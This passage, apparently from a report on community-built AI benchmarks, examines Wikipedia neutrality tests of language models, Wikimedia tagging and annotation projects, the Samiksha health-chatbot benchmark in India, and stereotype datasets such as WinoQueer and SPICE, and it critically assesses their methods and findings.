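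| **Labels** | Researchers infer them from the edits | Paid editors | Google's model proposes, volunteers accept |

### A neutrality test made from old edits

Under Wikipedia's neutrality policy, editors should, among other things, avoid stating opinions as facts and indicate how prominent opposing views are. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether general-purpose language models could apply this policy.

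They took their examples from the Wikipedia Neutrality Corpus. Pryzant and colleagues had built it from revisions made between 2004 and 2019 that editors had justified by citing neutrality. They dropped revisions that only corrected grammar, along with very small and very large changes, then paired each remaining original sentence, labeled biased, with its rewritten version, labeled neutral.

These labels are trace data, but they are more informative than reverts because the editor gave a reason. That reason supports only the "biased" labels, because an editor who removes one loaded word hasn't necessarily declared the rest of the sentence neutral. In one pair, the editor changed a claim that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" certain conditions to "treats", which makes the claim stronger. A model could sensibly apply the policy and call the new version biased, but its answer would be counted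 as wrong.

The corpus covers only biased wording, which a model can judge without looking anything up. The policy also requires due weight, meaning that an article should cover each view in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. An article about a factory closure could report only the company's side in calm language, and no sentence in it would look biased. Researchers therefore chose which part of the editors' policy to test.

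### Why the models got only 64 percent right

Ashkinaze and colleagues gave three models 300 sentences, half biased and half neutral. They tried three prompts, each with and without ten labelled examples. The first prompt left out Wikipedia's definition, the second included the policy text, and the third included the policy text and also described the kinds of biased wording in the corpus.

Guessing would get 50 percent right. The models averaged 58 percent, and the best prompt reached 64 percent according to the paper's summary, or 63 percent according to its detailed results. That score has a standard error of 2.8 points and, as the best of eighteen combinations, is probably partly due to luck.

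Adding the policy text made no statistically significant difference for any model. One possible explanation is that editors learn what the policy means from cases and arguments, which the text does not contain. But examples did not help much either. Without them, ChatGPT 3.5 labeled too many sentences biased (83 percent). Ten examples reduced that to 59 percent, but its accuracy barely changed. Mistral-Medium labeled too many sentences neutral.

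The models seemed to react to emotive words regardless of who was using them. They marked down a sentence that only reported that an advertisement had called Obama a hypocrite.

Nobody asked experienced editors to classify the same 300 sentences, so it is unclear what a good score would be. Ashkinaze and colleagues mention an earlier study in which crowdworkers identified the biased word in a sentence only 37 percent of the time. That different task had many possible answers, so the result cannot be compared with the models' 64 percent. If several editors labelled the sentences without seeing the original edits, their agreement with the corpus labels would show how much of the models' apparent failure comes from doubtful labels.

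Some evidence indicates that models can learn these labels. According to *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025), models trained specifically on editors' past neutrality decisions have generally performed well. This suggests the labels contain a pattern that general-purpose models had not picked up, though part of the pattern may be editors' habits rather than neutrality.

### Editors and crowdworkers disagree about the rewrites

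In a second test, GPT-4 rewrote 200 biased sentences under four sets of instructions. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared the words it removed with those the Wikipedia editor had removed. Recall is the share of the editor's removals that the model also made, and precision is the share of the model's removals that the editor also made. If an editor deletes only "unfortunately" and the model deletes that word and three others, recall is 1 and precision is 1/4.

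Across all the rewrites, recall was 0.79 and precision 0.37. GPT-4 changed about 14 words per sentence, while editors changed about four. It also added more words than it removed, while editors removed more than they added. Telling it to change only what was necessary helped somewhat. The most restrained version reached a precision of 0.47, but its recall fell to 0.67.

Judged against the editors' work, GPT-4 rewrote far too much. But 147 American crowdworkers who compared rewrites without knowing who had written them chose GPT-4's as more neutral about 70 percent of the time. If their choices had been the reference labels, GPT-4 would have scored higher than the Wikipedia editors, whose edits count as perfect when they are the reference.

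The crowdworkers may have been rewarding good style, since GPT-4 also tidied grammar and phrasing and they usually found its versions more fluent. Their only training was a short exercise in which the typical participant got two of three questions right. In other cases, GPT-4 arguably applied the policy better than the editor had. It removed "gimmick" from one sentence where the editor had left it in, and it avoided stating as fact that the herbal clinic's treatments worked.

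An editor who has to check every added word may still prefer the smaller change. Editors interviewed for *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) also complained that AI text often broke the neutrality policy because its tone was too positive or promotional.

### No rerun with newer models

The paper appeared at a conference in May 2026, but its results are much older. An earlier version, *Seeing Like an AI*, came out in July 2024, and the best model it tested was a GPT-4 release from that January. The 64 percent figure is therefore poor evidence about the models editors use in late 2026.

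Nobody seems to have repeated the test with newer models. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026), an October study of Korean Wikipedia, still cites the finding in the present tense as evidence that models apply the policy differently from editors.

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) used newer models to judge neutrality. The models rated whole articles from Wikipedia and Grokipedia, its AI-written rival, on a five-point scale, using a definition inspired by Wikipedia's policy. About 86 percent of the ratings stayed exactly the same when the researchers varied the prompt. This suggests the ratings are consistent, but they could still be consistently wrong, and the test doesn't show whether editors would agree with them.

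The Michigan test would be easy to rerun, but a high score would need careful interpretation because the old edits are public and a newer model may have seen both versions of a sentence in training. Using new edits would avoid this problem. Having several editors check each rewrite would correct doubtful "neutral" labels, such as the one on the herbal clinic.

### The 2024 call for tests of Wikimedia's principles

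The neutrality benchmark is one of the few tests that fit a proposal in *Wikimedia data for AI* (Johnson, Kaffee and Redi, 2024). Two of the three worked at the Wikimedia Foundation and the third at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The paper points out that AI developers use Wikipedia heavily but mostly test models on tasks that matter to readers, such as answering questions. A good score on those tasks is weak evidence that a model can help an editor.

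They proposed benchmarks based on Wikipedia's three core content policies: neutrality, verifiability (readers must be able to check claims against reliable sources) and no original research (articles must not draw conclusions that go beyond the sources). For each policy, they looked for tests of a model's ability to write text that follows the policy and its ability to judge whether existing text does.

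They found at least one benchmark for each ability under verifiability, original research and neutral wording, though mostly in English. Due weight was the clearest gap. WikiContradict, the closest test of due weight in writing, checks how a model summarises sources that contradict each other. They found no test of whether a model can tell that an existing article gives a fringe theory too much space.

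Johnson and colleagues deliberately did not cover judgments about which sources are reliable, because they considered it undesirable to leave such decisions to AI. All three policies depend on these judgments, and English Wikipedia keeps a list of disputed sources that reflects long discussions among editors. A task may therefore have low coverage because a community does not want a model to do it at all.

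Using policies as the list of concepts is quick because the policies already exist, and it gives editors some influence without asking them to label anything. Johnson and colleagues call the three content policies an important first step, but they do not describe surveying editors about where to start. These policies also concern only what an article contains, so even a benchmark that covered all three fully would omit how patrollers treat newcomers.

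Little work can be traced to the call. *WETBench* (2025) and *TSM-Bench* (2026) both include Wikipedia's neutrality policy in prompts that tell a model to rewrite biased text. They then test whether detection software can recognise the result as machine-written, which is useful to editors but doesn't measure whether the rewrite is neutral. The gap on due weight seems to remain.

### WikiAnnotate: $21 for five articles

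WikiAnnotate comes closer to what the call asked for, because it collects new judgements from editors about many aspects of an article. Sage Ross works at Wiki Education, a non-profit that helps university teachers assign Wikipedia editing to their students. Some students now paste in text from chatbots. The citations often look right, but the cited source frequently does not contain the claim, as Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) explains. In March 2026, English Wikipedia banned adding chatbot text to articles, though it still allows the use of AI for minor copyediting and translation.

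Wiki Education already runs student edits through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. Ross worries that a warning from a detector feels like an accusation of cheating and doesn't tell students what is wrong with their text. WikiAnnotate is meant to supply data for a tool that would measure specific faults in an article and show how AI use affects its quality.

Editors with at least 1,000 edits assess articles in batches of five, on general aspects of quality and on things that AI usually does badly, such as representing a source accurately. The project pays $21 per batch and expects a batch to take 30 to 60 minutes, which works out to $21 to $42 an hour.

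That works out at 6 to 12 minutes per article, which is enough to notice promotional writing or a missing section. It leaves very little time to open several sources and check whether they support the text, and unsupported text is the fault that Wiki Education worries about most. Paying by the batch also rewards speed. Participants in the Wikibench trial instead received a fixed daily sum once they had met a minimum.

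The research team apparently designed the categories. Editors have had an indirect influence, because Ross mentions Wikipedia's detailed quality standards as a model for the planned tool, but Ross describes no stage at which they could propose or rewrite categories. The team probably overlaps with the group that studies AI use among Wiki Education's students, which consists of Ross, two researchers at Princeton University and one at the University of Mississippi.

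The threshold of 1,000 edits is a reasonable way to find people who know the policies. But it would have excluded the least active participant in the Wikibench trial, who had made about 900 edits on English Wikipedia, unless work on other wikis counted. More importantly, it excludes nearly all the students whose writing the tool would assess. They might not be good judges of an encyclopedia article, but they could say whether a category describes a fault they would know how to fix. Ross criticizes detectors for failing to provide such descriptions.

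No results from WikiAnnotate seem to have appeared by early December 2026. Ross announced it in *The Signpost*, Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper. The announcement drew no comments on the newspaper's website, though editors may have discussed it elsewhere. It is unclear whether several editors assess each article, which would show where experienced editors disagree.

### Computer-Aided Tagging: volunteers say yes to Google

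Paid annotators form their own opinion of an article, whereas volunteers using Computer-Aided Tagging reviewed tags that a machine suggested for pictures on Commons. The tool was meant for describing pictures, not testing AI, but developers often build evaluation datasets in the same way, by having people confirm labels that a model proposes.

*Computer-Aided Tagging on Wikimedia Commons* (Yu and McDonald, 2026) describes how the tool worked. When someone uploaded a picture, Google's general-purpose image-recognition service analysed the pixels and returned labels such as "tree". The tool matched each label to a Wikidata entry, which made the label available in many languages, and showed the results to a volunteer, who could accept individual tags or skip the picture. It saved accepted tags as "Depicts" statements, which record what a picture shows. Volunteers' decisions did not go back to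 Google to improve the model.

The tool went out of service in September 2023. To find out what had gone wrong, Yu and McDonald analysed 595 comments by 160 people on 11 wiki pages. They invited 119 of these people to an interview and spoke with 16 in late 2024. Each interviewee described some of their own recent uploads, then reacted to the tags that Google's service suggested for those uploads.

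Volunteers using the tool had to judge whether a tag was correct, but contributors had never agreed on what "depicts" meant. One interviewee had photographed a jumping spider and wondered whether to record the exact species, a spider, an animal, or the eyes, legs and leaf that were also visible. Another complained that people marked pictures of trees as depicting Seattle. A photograph of a cliff diver could illustrate an article about diving, but one contributor had used it for an article about parabolas.

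Many suggestions were true but useless. Google's service labelled a picture of the countryside "green", and a volunteer accepted the tag, so Commons recorded that the picture depicted green. Contributors blamed the tool more than the volunteer, because it encouraged newcomers to add as many tags as possible, which left experienced editors to clean up.

The deeper objection was about the purpose of Commons, which contributors value for unusual and specific educational images. One insisted that the point was "not to create a stock photo repository". Commons already had descriptions and a category system that volunteers had built over some twenty years. A category could record who was in a historic photograph or which book a drawing came from, but the tool analyzed only the pixels. Yu and McDonald explain that relying on pixels alone was partly deliberate, because it gave people in every language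 the same suggestions.

Contributors also normally collaborate on tagging pictures. Someone unsure of a garment might enter "cloth" and expect a person who knows Indian fashion to replace it with "salwar kameez". The tool offered no way to discuss a suggestion or flag it for a specialist. The extra tags also did little for search. Wikidata records that a beagle is a dog, but the search engine could not use that information to include beagles in a search for dogs. Many contributors saw no benefit from the work and stopped.

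Yu and McDonald conclude that these problems contributed to the shutdown. Their evidence explains the contributors' dissatisfaction well, but it is weaker on the decision to shut down the tool, because they did not invite for interviews the six people who appeared to be Foundation researchers responsible for it. Their sample also favours people who cared enough to comment, and most interviewees were veterans. They don't report how many suggestions volunteers accepted or how many accepted tags were wrong, so it is unclear whether the "green" countryside example is typical.

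The saved tags would make a poor test set. If a picture has no "dog" tag, a volunteer may have rejected the tag or skipped the picture, or Google may never have suggested it. Treating the missing tag as evidence that there is no dog would penalise a model that correctly detected one. Google's model would also have an advantage, because its suggestions determined which tags volunteers could easily accept.

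Some contributors wanted AI help with narrower jobs of their own choosing. One proposed sorting the 30,000 or more fireworks photographs on Commons by colour, using a list of about ten, and guessed that Google's service would get 95 percent right. Volunteers would choose the pictures, the concept and the possible answers, and the machine would do the tedious labelling. A tag like "green", which was absurd on a picture of the countryside, would be useful for fireworks.

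## Samiksha: a health chatbot benchmark built with communities in India

Samiksha is a benchmark for health chatbots in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Its builders had to assemble a community before they could ask it to make decisions. Wikipedia's editors can agree on what a label means because they already share policies, talk pages and a habit of debate, which people in India who ask a chatbot about a fever or a pregnancy do not. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat et al., 2026) describes how the builders assembled this community between June and August 2025.

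### Three partners, five health organisations and fifteen writers

Karya, which offers paid digital work to people with few other opportunities, recruited and trained the participants and ran the data collection. The Collective Intelligence Project, which wants the public to have more say in AI, came up with the community-centred design. Microsoft Research India advised on methods.

The partners worked through civil society organisations, such as health charities, rather than going straight to the public. When it announced the pilot, the Collective Intelligence Project presented this as its way to get meaningful input from people on the ground. Five organisations took part, four of which had already deployed a chatbot, and each chose one representative for the interviews. None received payment, though the team plans to pay organisations in future rounds.

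The representatives warned that their observations were no substitute for hearing from users. For that, the project relied on 15 data workers who regularly used chatbots, five native speakers of each language. Eleven were women, all were between 19 and 36, and all but one had an undergraduate or graduate education.

Hamna and colleagues treat these workers as representative end users. The workers probably resemble the people who already use chatbots in India, but they are less like the low-income and rural patients whom many such organisations serve. Everyone who wrote questions for the topic "senior care" was 36 or younger.

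### From interviews to 810 questions

The researchers had planned to collect questions and model answers from the organisations, but the representatives could spare only a few hour-long sessions, so the interviews became loose conversations about what patients ask, where chatbots mislead them and what a good reply looks like. The researchers drew up eight topics from their notes, including maternal health, chronic conditions and access to local clinics, and added a ninth for everything else.

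Each data worker then wrote roughly six questions on every topic, imagining they were asking a doctor, nurse or pharmacist. They could skip topics that made them uncomfortable. Coordinators sent back questions that were vague or sounded like a textbook. This produced 270 questions per language, or 810 in total.

The project also had questions that people had typed into a health chatbot. The team removed duplicates, administrative messages and personal details, and the workers adapted 260 of the remaining questions from English into each language. The team then left all 780 adapted questions out of the evaluation. Many came from the middle of a conversation and made little sense alone, and others named medicines or government schemes that did not apply in other regions. Non-experts also struggled with some of the wording. One user had asked "how to take the shadow pill", probably meaning Chhaya,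 an Indian contraceptive whose name means "shadow".

These are sensible reasons, but the benchmark lost the only questions users had asked without prompting from a researcher. Hamna and colleagues acknowledge that the written questions lean towards general information and away from urgent problems, which chatbot logs tend to capture better. The sample questions also influenced the writers, and one about a snakebite led to several about rat bites. The number of questions on a subject is therefore poor evidence of how often people need help with it.

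### Questions that a medical exam would probably leave out

One Kannada speaker asked how to complain about a nearby primary health centre that asks patients for money. A medical exam question would more likely start with the symptoms of a patient who is already seeing a doctor. In one of the researchers' sample questions, a woman whose gynaecologist tells her mother everything wants to change doctors without making things awkward.

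Knowing the complaints procedure is not enough to answer the clinic question well. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) describe a chatbot answer that gave detailed instructions for filing a complaint. They suggest that a good answer would recognise that the patient may fear retaliation and have no other clinic to go to, and that it might recommend approaching a community health worker or complaining as a group. The example is one of four hand-picked illustrations, which cannot show how common the problem is.

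Hamna and colleagues argue that existing medical benchmarks lack this kind of grounding in people's lives, but they did not test this claim. Their evidence is a table comparing Samiksha with five other datasets on features such as long answers and Indian culture. They did not search those datasets for similar questions. They also did not ask doctors to write questions on the same nine topics, though a doctor who has worked in a rural clinic may well have thought of the bribe.

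They also did not compare the models' scores with those on an expert-written benchmark, although Eka Care, one of the five organisations, had helped to produce MedMCQA-Indic, a translation of medical entrance exam questions into Indian languages. Running the same models on both benchmarks could have shown whether the model with the best exam score also gave the answers that people found most useful.

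### What the organisations wanted, and what raters scored

The researchers turned the organisations' advice into four criteria: clarity, helpfulness, accuracy, and completeness without wordiness. Much of the advice did not get its own criterion.

| What the organisations wanted from an answer | Closest criterion |
|---|---|
| Simple, relatable language | Clarity |
| Enough information, but not too much | Completeness |
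| Questions about missing details before any advice | None |
| A reassuring tone and no hasty diagnosis | None |
| Attention to the user's family and social situation | None |

One reason is that the test allowed each model only one reply. A model that responded to a vague question by asking for the patient's age and symptoms would have done what the organisations wanted, but a rater could fairly have marked it down for not answering.

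The organisations also disagreed with each other. One favoured reassurance even if it was slightly optimistic, while another wanted complete facts with references. They reported that community health workers liked short answers and patients preferred longer, more comforting ones. The four criteria are broad enough to fit all these views, so two raters could score the same answer differently for completeness and both be applying the criterion correctly.

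Community members had their greatest influence on the questions. They decided what to ask within the nine topics, and they later judged the answers. The organisations influenced the topics and criteria, but the researchers wrote the final versions, chose the models and decided which questions to keep. Hamna and colleagues describe no stage at which the data workers could rewrite a criterion the way Wikibench's participants rewrote the definition of "damaging".

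### How 23 people rated 2,430 answers

Three language models answered all 810 questions: Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B and Sarvam-M, which an Indian company built. The raters were 23 native speakers, 12 of whom had also written questions. For each of the 2,430 answers, they chose "yes", "somewhat" or "no" on every criterion and recorded a voice note explaining each choice. They also compared pairs of answers and picked the one they personally preferred.

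Workers earned 10 rupees for each question they wrote or adapted and 20 rupees for each evaluation task. If one task covered one answer or one pair, the 1,590 questions and 4,860 evaluations cost 113,100 rupees, or about $1,300. Hamna and colleagues do not report how long the tasks took, so readers cannot calculate an hourly wage.

Raters gave Qwen3 the highest average score, with Sarvam-M close behind and Llama last. GPT-4o and Sarvam-M also scored the answers as automated judges, using the same criteria. Their average scores ranked the models similarly, but they gave nearly every answer close to full marks. On individual answers, the judges' scores correlated at about 0.40 with each other and only 0.13 with the human scores. Agreement between GPT-4o and the humans was weakest on helpfulness (0.09) and strongest on accuracy (0.16).

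### Could inconsistent raters explain the 0.13?

A low correlation between human and machine scores could mean that the human raters were inconsistent. The usual check is how well the raters agree with each other, but Hamna and colleagues do not report this. Mukherjee and colleagues, who reused the data, could not calculate it because the dataset does not identify individual raters. They count 9,720 human scores, exactly one per criterion for each answer, and give the number of raters as 15 instead of 23.

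A rough calculation can still test this explanation. Suppose the human raters and the two judges have only one thing in common, a sense of how good each answer really is, and everything else in their scores is noise. The correlation between any two of them is then the product of their correlations with true quality. If these are *h* for a human and *g* and *s* for the judges, then

*gs* = 0.40 and *hg* = *hs* = 0.13, so *h*² = (0.13 × 0.13)/0.40 ≈ 0.04.

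Two human raters would have a correlation of *h*², so they would have to agree barely more often than chance, which seems unlikely. In Pariksha, an earlier evaluation in Indian languages with three raters per answer, Mukherjee and colleagues found correlations of about 0.36 between raters on two subjective criteria. If Samiksha's raters were nearly as consistent, the judges must have shared some preference that the raters did not.

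That preference could reflect a bias towards polished, textbook-like answers, or both judges could have detected medical errors that the raters missed. Mukherjee and colleagues show that agreement among judges does not prove that they judge as people do, but only doctors' ratings of the same answers could show whether the judges or the raters were right about the medicine.

Newer judges did little better. On a subset of 405 answers, GPT-5.5's scores had a correlation of 0.12 with the human scores. The highest correlation, 0.18, came from a version of Sarvam-M that the researchers trained on human ratings and then prompted with more rated examples.

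### Pleasant answers that are medically wrong

Raters judged accuracy by whether the information seemed trustworthy and correct "based on general knowledge". They said afterwards that they found this hard to judge, even as a general impression, and felt more confident about clarity and relevance. When they compared two answers, they had no guidance on what made one better, so they could have preferred a warm, fluent answer that contained a dangerous mistake.

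Hamna and colleagues chose not to have experts write reference answers. They argue that this would take too much expert time, that open-ended questions have no single right answer, and that official answers would bring back the institutional biases they wanted to avoid. Their argument is convincing for the woman who wants to change gynaecologists, but much less so for the worker who asked how to control diabetes without tablets or the one who asked whether papaya leaves help with dengue. Doctors could have listed the dangerous errors for such questions without writing a model answer. An answer that encouraged someone to stop taking necessary medicine would then fail, even if it sounded kind.

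Lay raters can also trust doctors too much. In one question, older women at home recommend breastfeeding a baby immediately after birth, but the hospital's doctors prevent it. Hamna and colleagues describe this as a tension between family elders and hospital protocols. The World Health Organization also recommends starting within an hour of birth, so in most cases the older women are right. A rater who assumed the doctors were right could have marked down a correct answer.

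Nobody measured how often raters made either mistake. Hamna and colleagues conclude that experts need a separate set of criteria for judging accuracy and safety. Until those criteria exist, Samiksha's scores are reasonable evidence of whether people find an answer clear and useful, but not of whether it is safe to follow.

### The 2026 expansion and its experts

Bhat, Hamna and colleagues report in *Samiksha* that the project grew in 2026 to 23,785 questions in 11 languages. It now covers law, education and finance as well as health, and 14 organisations contributed to the topics. People made about 150,000 assessments of answers from 14 models. Health answers received the lowest average scores of the four fields, and raters comparing two answers were most likely to call both bad when the answers were about health. Sri Lanka has run a smaller version of the process, according to the Collective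 Intelligence Project's January 2026 post *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit*.

Raters had struggled to judge accuracy, so in the new version they rate how much they trust the answer. They can say they would trust it completely, trust it after checking it themselves, or want an expert to check it. People can do this honestly without medical training, but they may still trust a false answer that sounds confident.

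Another new criterion measures how well the answer reflects the user's local context, which is closer to what the health organisations had wanted in the pilot. The gap between the best and worst models was wider on this criterion than on any other, at 0.30 on a scale from 1 to 3. Some failures would have been easy for an outsider to miss. When a Bengali speaker in India asked about paying an electricity bill online, the model recommended payment services used in Bangladesh. The question did not mention a country, so a rater in Dhaka might have considered the answer appropriate.

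The team also held workshops with 11 experts from six organisations. Those in the health workshop wanted strict limits on chatbots, including no prescriptions or doses. They said that if symptoms might be urgent, a chatbot should not suggest yoga or home remedies alongside a visit to the doctor, because a frightened user may try the remedy and delay the visit. An ordinary rater could easily prefer the answer with both suggestions, since it looks more complete and less alarming. The organisations were useful intermediaries because they knew how patients might act on an answer. The 2026 human ratings have no criterion for whether an answer respects these limits.

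The Collective Intelligence Project says that experts reviewed a representative sample of the community's ratings and that the two groups' judgements aligned, but it gives no figures. Bhat and colleagues describe a more modest exercise, in which experts rated a small selection of answers, mostly in English, and then discussed them. They report no measure of agreement between the experts and the data workers, so the claim of alignment does little to address the worry about medical mistakes.

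### GPT-5 comes last, second and first

Raters who scored one answer at a time ranked GPT-5 last of the 14 models, while the automated judges ranked it first. Bhat and colleagues call this the "GPT-5 paradox" and suggest that people disliked its long, jargon-filled answers, which gave little practical advice for Indian users.

But people who compared two answers side by side ranked GPT-5 second overall, and first in Kannada and Telugu. So the contrast is partly between two ways of asking people, and the scoring rule may help explain it. For content and language, raters tick faults from a list. An answer gets 3 points with no faults, 2 with one and 1 with two or more. Trust and local context also get 1 to 3 points, and the final score is the average of all four.

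| | Long, detailed answer | Short, bland answer |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 2 (too long) | 3 |
| Language | 2 (does not flow) | 3 |
| Trust | 2 (after checking) | 2 (after checking) |
| Local context | 3 (complete) | 2 (partial) |
| **Average** | **2.25** | **2.50** |

In this invented example, the short answer gets the higher score, but a rater who saw both might prefer the long one because it solves the problem. The rule also penalizes two small slips in grammar and word choice as much as four faults that make an answer unreadable.

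The averages were also close together, ranging from 2.68 for Qwen3-235B-Instruct in first place to about 2.43 for GPT-5 in last, so a few strict raters or difficult languages could have moved a model several places. Comparing answers side by side reduces this problem because the same person judges both models. Bhat and colleagues had a second person's rating for most of the answers this time. They report that the top three models stayed in the same order whichever set of ratings they used, with moderate disagreement in the middle of the ranking. They do not give a correlation between raters.

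Across all models, the human and automated rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.27. Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The human and automated rankings therefore put about 64 percent of pairs in the same order, compared with an average of 50 percent for random rankings.

Bhat and colleagues gave two of the judges examples of human-rated answers to bring their ratings closer to people's. GPT-5 then fell from first to sixth in the Sarvam-M judge's ranking. The researchers suggest that developers could use a judge like this while training new models. If the raters missed a medical error in the examples, the judge might learn not to penalize it, and a model trained on the judge's scores could repeat the error to patients.

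## Stereotype tests written with the people they describe

Samiksha's builders did not check how many of their questions already had counterparts in older medical benchmarks. Such a check is easier for a stereotype test, which is basically a list of claims about groups of people and can be compared with other lists. Several projects have written these lists with people who know the stereotypes first-hand, and their lists contain many entries that earlier ones lack. The additional entries could mean better coverage, or that the projects put in more work, accepted weaker entries or asked different people.

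### From 295 people's answers to 45,540 sentence pairs

Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023) surveyed 295 LGBTQ+ adults for *WinoQueer*, recruiting them through mailing lists, online communities and social media. They asked respondents which stereotypes or biases had harmed them, and counted anything from emotional discomfort to violence or a lost job as harm. Of those who gave their age and country, 79 percent were under 30 and 76 percent lived in the United States.

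The researchers reduced the answers to 182 short phrases, such as "have family issues". They put each phrase into template sentences about one or more of nine groups, including lesbian, bisexual and asexual people. They paired every sentence with one that made the same claim about straight or cisgender (not transgender) people. This produced 45,540 pairs, or about 250 per phrase. Most pairs repeat a claim with a different name or template, so the number of phrases is a better measure of coverage than the number of pairs.

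### How a model's preference becomes a score

Take the fairly mild pair "Asexual people are unhappy" and "Straight people are unhappy". A model such as BERT, which learned by filling in blanks, sees each sentence with one of the shared words hidden at a time. The test records the probability the model gives to the hidden word. For a sentence *S* with shared words *u*₁ to *u*ₙ,

score(*S*) = 100 × [log *P*(*u*₁ | rest of *S*) + … + log *P*(*u*ₙ | rest of *S*)].

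Here are some invented probabilities.

| Hidden word | Sentence about asexual people | Sentence about straight people |
|---|---|---|
| people | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| are | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| unhappy | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| **Product** | **0.0096** | **0.0048** |
| **Score** | **−465** | **−534** |

The sentence about asexual people scores higher, so the pair counts as biased. A model's overall score is the percentage of pairs that count as biased, and 50 is ideal. For models that generate text from left to right, such as GPT-2, each word's probability depends only on the words before it.

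Word probabilities unrelated to the stereotype can also affect the result. "Straight" also describes lines and roads, so a model might assign "people" a lower probability next to it. If that probability is 0.2, and the model gives "unhappy" a probability of 0.02 for straight people and 0.01 for asexual people, the products are 0.0048 for the asexual sentence and 0.0032 for the straight one. The pair still counts as biased, although the model associates unhappiness more with straight people.

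In 2023, 20 models, all small by today's standards, preferred the stereotyped sentence to its partner in an average of 66.5% of pairs, where 50% would be neutral. One version of GPT-2 was fairly neutral overall, at 55.8%, but scored 27% on pairs about transgender people and 97% on pairs about asexual people. Gaps this large may partly reflect how the model handles the group names, and they make the overall average hard to interpret.

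### What the survey added to earlier tests

WinoQueer's format comes from CrowS-Pairs, a 2020 test written by crowdworkers. Felkner and colleagues point out that CrowS-Pairs treats being LGBTQ+ as a single attribute, while some other tests assume that the same stereotypes harm every subgroup. WinoQueer separates the groups, and its average scores ranged from 60 for "queer" to 76 for "asexual", a difference that a test with one category would not show.

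Felkner and colleagues made the nine groups by sorting a list of terms from an earlier academic paper, not from the survey. The survey supplied the 182 phrases. WinoQueer clearly has finer categories than CrowS-Pairs and probably names new harms as well, but nobody has measured how many of its phrases CrowS-Pairs already contained.

A language model can distort what a community reported when it turns survey answers into a dataset. In a follow-up, *GPT is Not an Annotator*, Felkner, Thompson and May (2024) gave GPT-3.5 the same survey answers and had it extract the phrases. By their count, 38 percent of its phrases were correct and another 22 percent needed only grammatical fixes. But 31 percent expressed something the respondent had not written, often a stock phrase such as "are confused", and 6 percent reversed the meaning. For example, when lesbians reported that people had catcalled them,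 GPT-3.5 sometimes wrote that lesbians catcall others.

The resulting test had 45,468 sentence pairs, almost as many as the original, so the loss could not be detected from its size. Models' scores on the two versions were only weakly related (R² = 0.14, where 1 would be a perfect fit). The researchers judged GPT-3.5's phrases against their own reading of the answers. Newer models would probably do much better.

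The same follow-up includes WinoSemitism, a test based on a survey of 203 Jewish people. StereoSet, a widely used earlier test, covers stereotypes about Christianity, Islam and Hinduism but has none about Jews. That gap is clear from StereoSet's list of religions, but the survey was useful for deciding what the new test should contain.

### Dutch respondents reject 26 stereotypes and add 22

In *WinoQueer-NL*, Beuk and Spanakis (2026) translated WinoQueer's phrases into Dutch and asked 43 LGBTQ+ Dutch speakers whether they recognised them. Six to nine people rated each of the 171 phrases that remained after translation. The researchers dropped 26 phrases recognised by fewer than 30 percent of those with an opinion, and added 22 that respondents wrote in.

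The rejections are good evidence that participation improved the test, because a translator could not easily have known which American stereotypes are unfamiliar in the Netherlands. With only seven raters, though, a single vote could decide whether a phrase stayed in the test, since at least three people had to recognise it.

Each of the 22 added phrases needed only one respondent's report. Nobody else voted on whether the stereotype was familiar, and Beuk and Spanakis acknowledge that this is weaker validation. If the new phrases had passed the vote at the same rate as the old ones (145 of 171), about 19 would have been kept.

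It is also unclear whether the additions are specifically Dutch. They include "have blue hair", "wear nail polish" and "don't want children", which Americans would probably recognise too. Another 43 Americans might have added some of the same phrases, because new respondents mention things that earlier ones missed.

Later results from the translated tests are mixed. On the Dutch version, individual results for Dutch and multilingual models ranged from 97 on pairs about transgender people to 6 on pairs about gay people, although the average was close to the ideal score of 50. *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports lower scores for a German translation than for the English original, and adds a second score for the strength of each preference. The method requires a model's word probabilities, so Felkner and colleagues could not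 apply it to commercial models available only through prompting.

### 655 Indian students and 500 new identity terms

*Building Socio-culturally Inclusive Stereotype Resources with Community Engagement* (Dev, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) describes SPICE, a dataset of more than 2,000 stereotypes collected in India, and compares it with earlier lists. The researchers recruited students at public universities because these reserve places for disadvantaged castes and other groups. Local coordinators distributed 100 surveys at each of eight sites, one urban and one suburban in each of four regions, and 655 were usable. Participants received 1,000 rupees for about half an hour's work.

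Each student wrote down 5 to 15 stereotypes about any groups they chose, splitting each stereotype into a group and an attribute, such as "Gujaratis" and "business persons". In the older method, researchers compiled lists of groups and attributes, and Indian annotators marked which combinations were stereotypes. *SeeGULL* (Jha, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, 2023) had instead used language models to suggest stereotypes from around the world, which people then checked.

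Those two earlier resources covered 27 Indian identity terms between them, and SPICE added about 500. It added fewer new groups than terms, because Dev and colleagues merged spelling variants but kept "female", "woman" and "girl" separate. A fairer comparison uses the 17 state identities that appear in both SPICE and the earlier resources. The earlier resources had 33 stereotypes about these identities, and SPICE had over 140 more.

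The new entries also changed the results of a test in which a model reads "The Punjabi person bought a cake" and must decide whether "The loud person bought a cake" follows. The correct answer is that the first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second. Adding SPICE's regional stereotypes to the earlier ones raised the share of wrong, stereotyped inferences for all four models. The increase was smallest for BART (from 9.1 to 11.5 percent) and largest for XLNet (from 7.5 to 16.0 percent). The models therefore failed more often on the new entries than on the old ones, but Dev and colleagues added only SPICE's most frequently reported stereotypes, which models are more likely to have picked up from their training text.

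SPICE's contributors often described other people. Students in the north, east and west reported the stereotype that people from North East India are "Chinese", but the survey had no site in the North East. Only 6 percent of participants belonged to the Scheduled Castes and 4 percent to the Scheduled Tribes, compared with about 17 and 9 percent of Indians in the 2011 census. Most participants (92.5 percent) were aged 18 to 24. The survey asked which stereotypes students knew, so it could show what people say about a group without showing what hurts its members most, which WinoQueer examined.

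### 304 stereotypes in 16 languages

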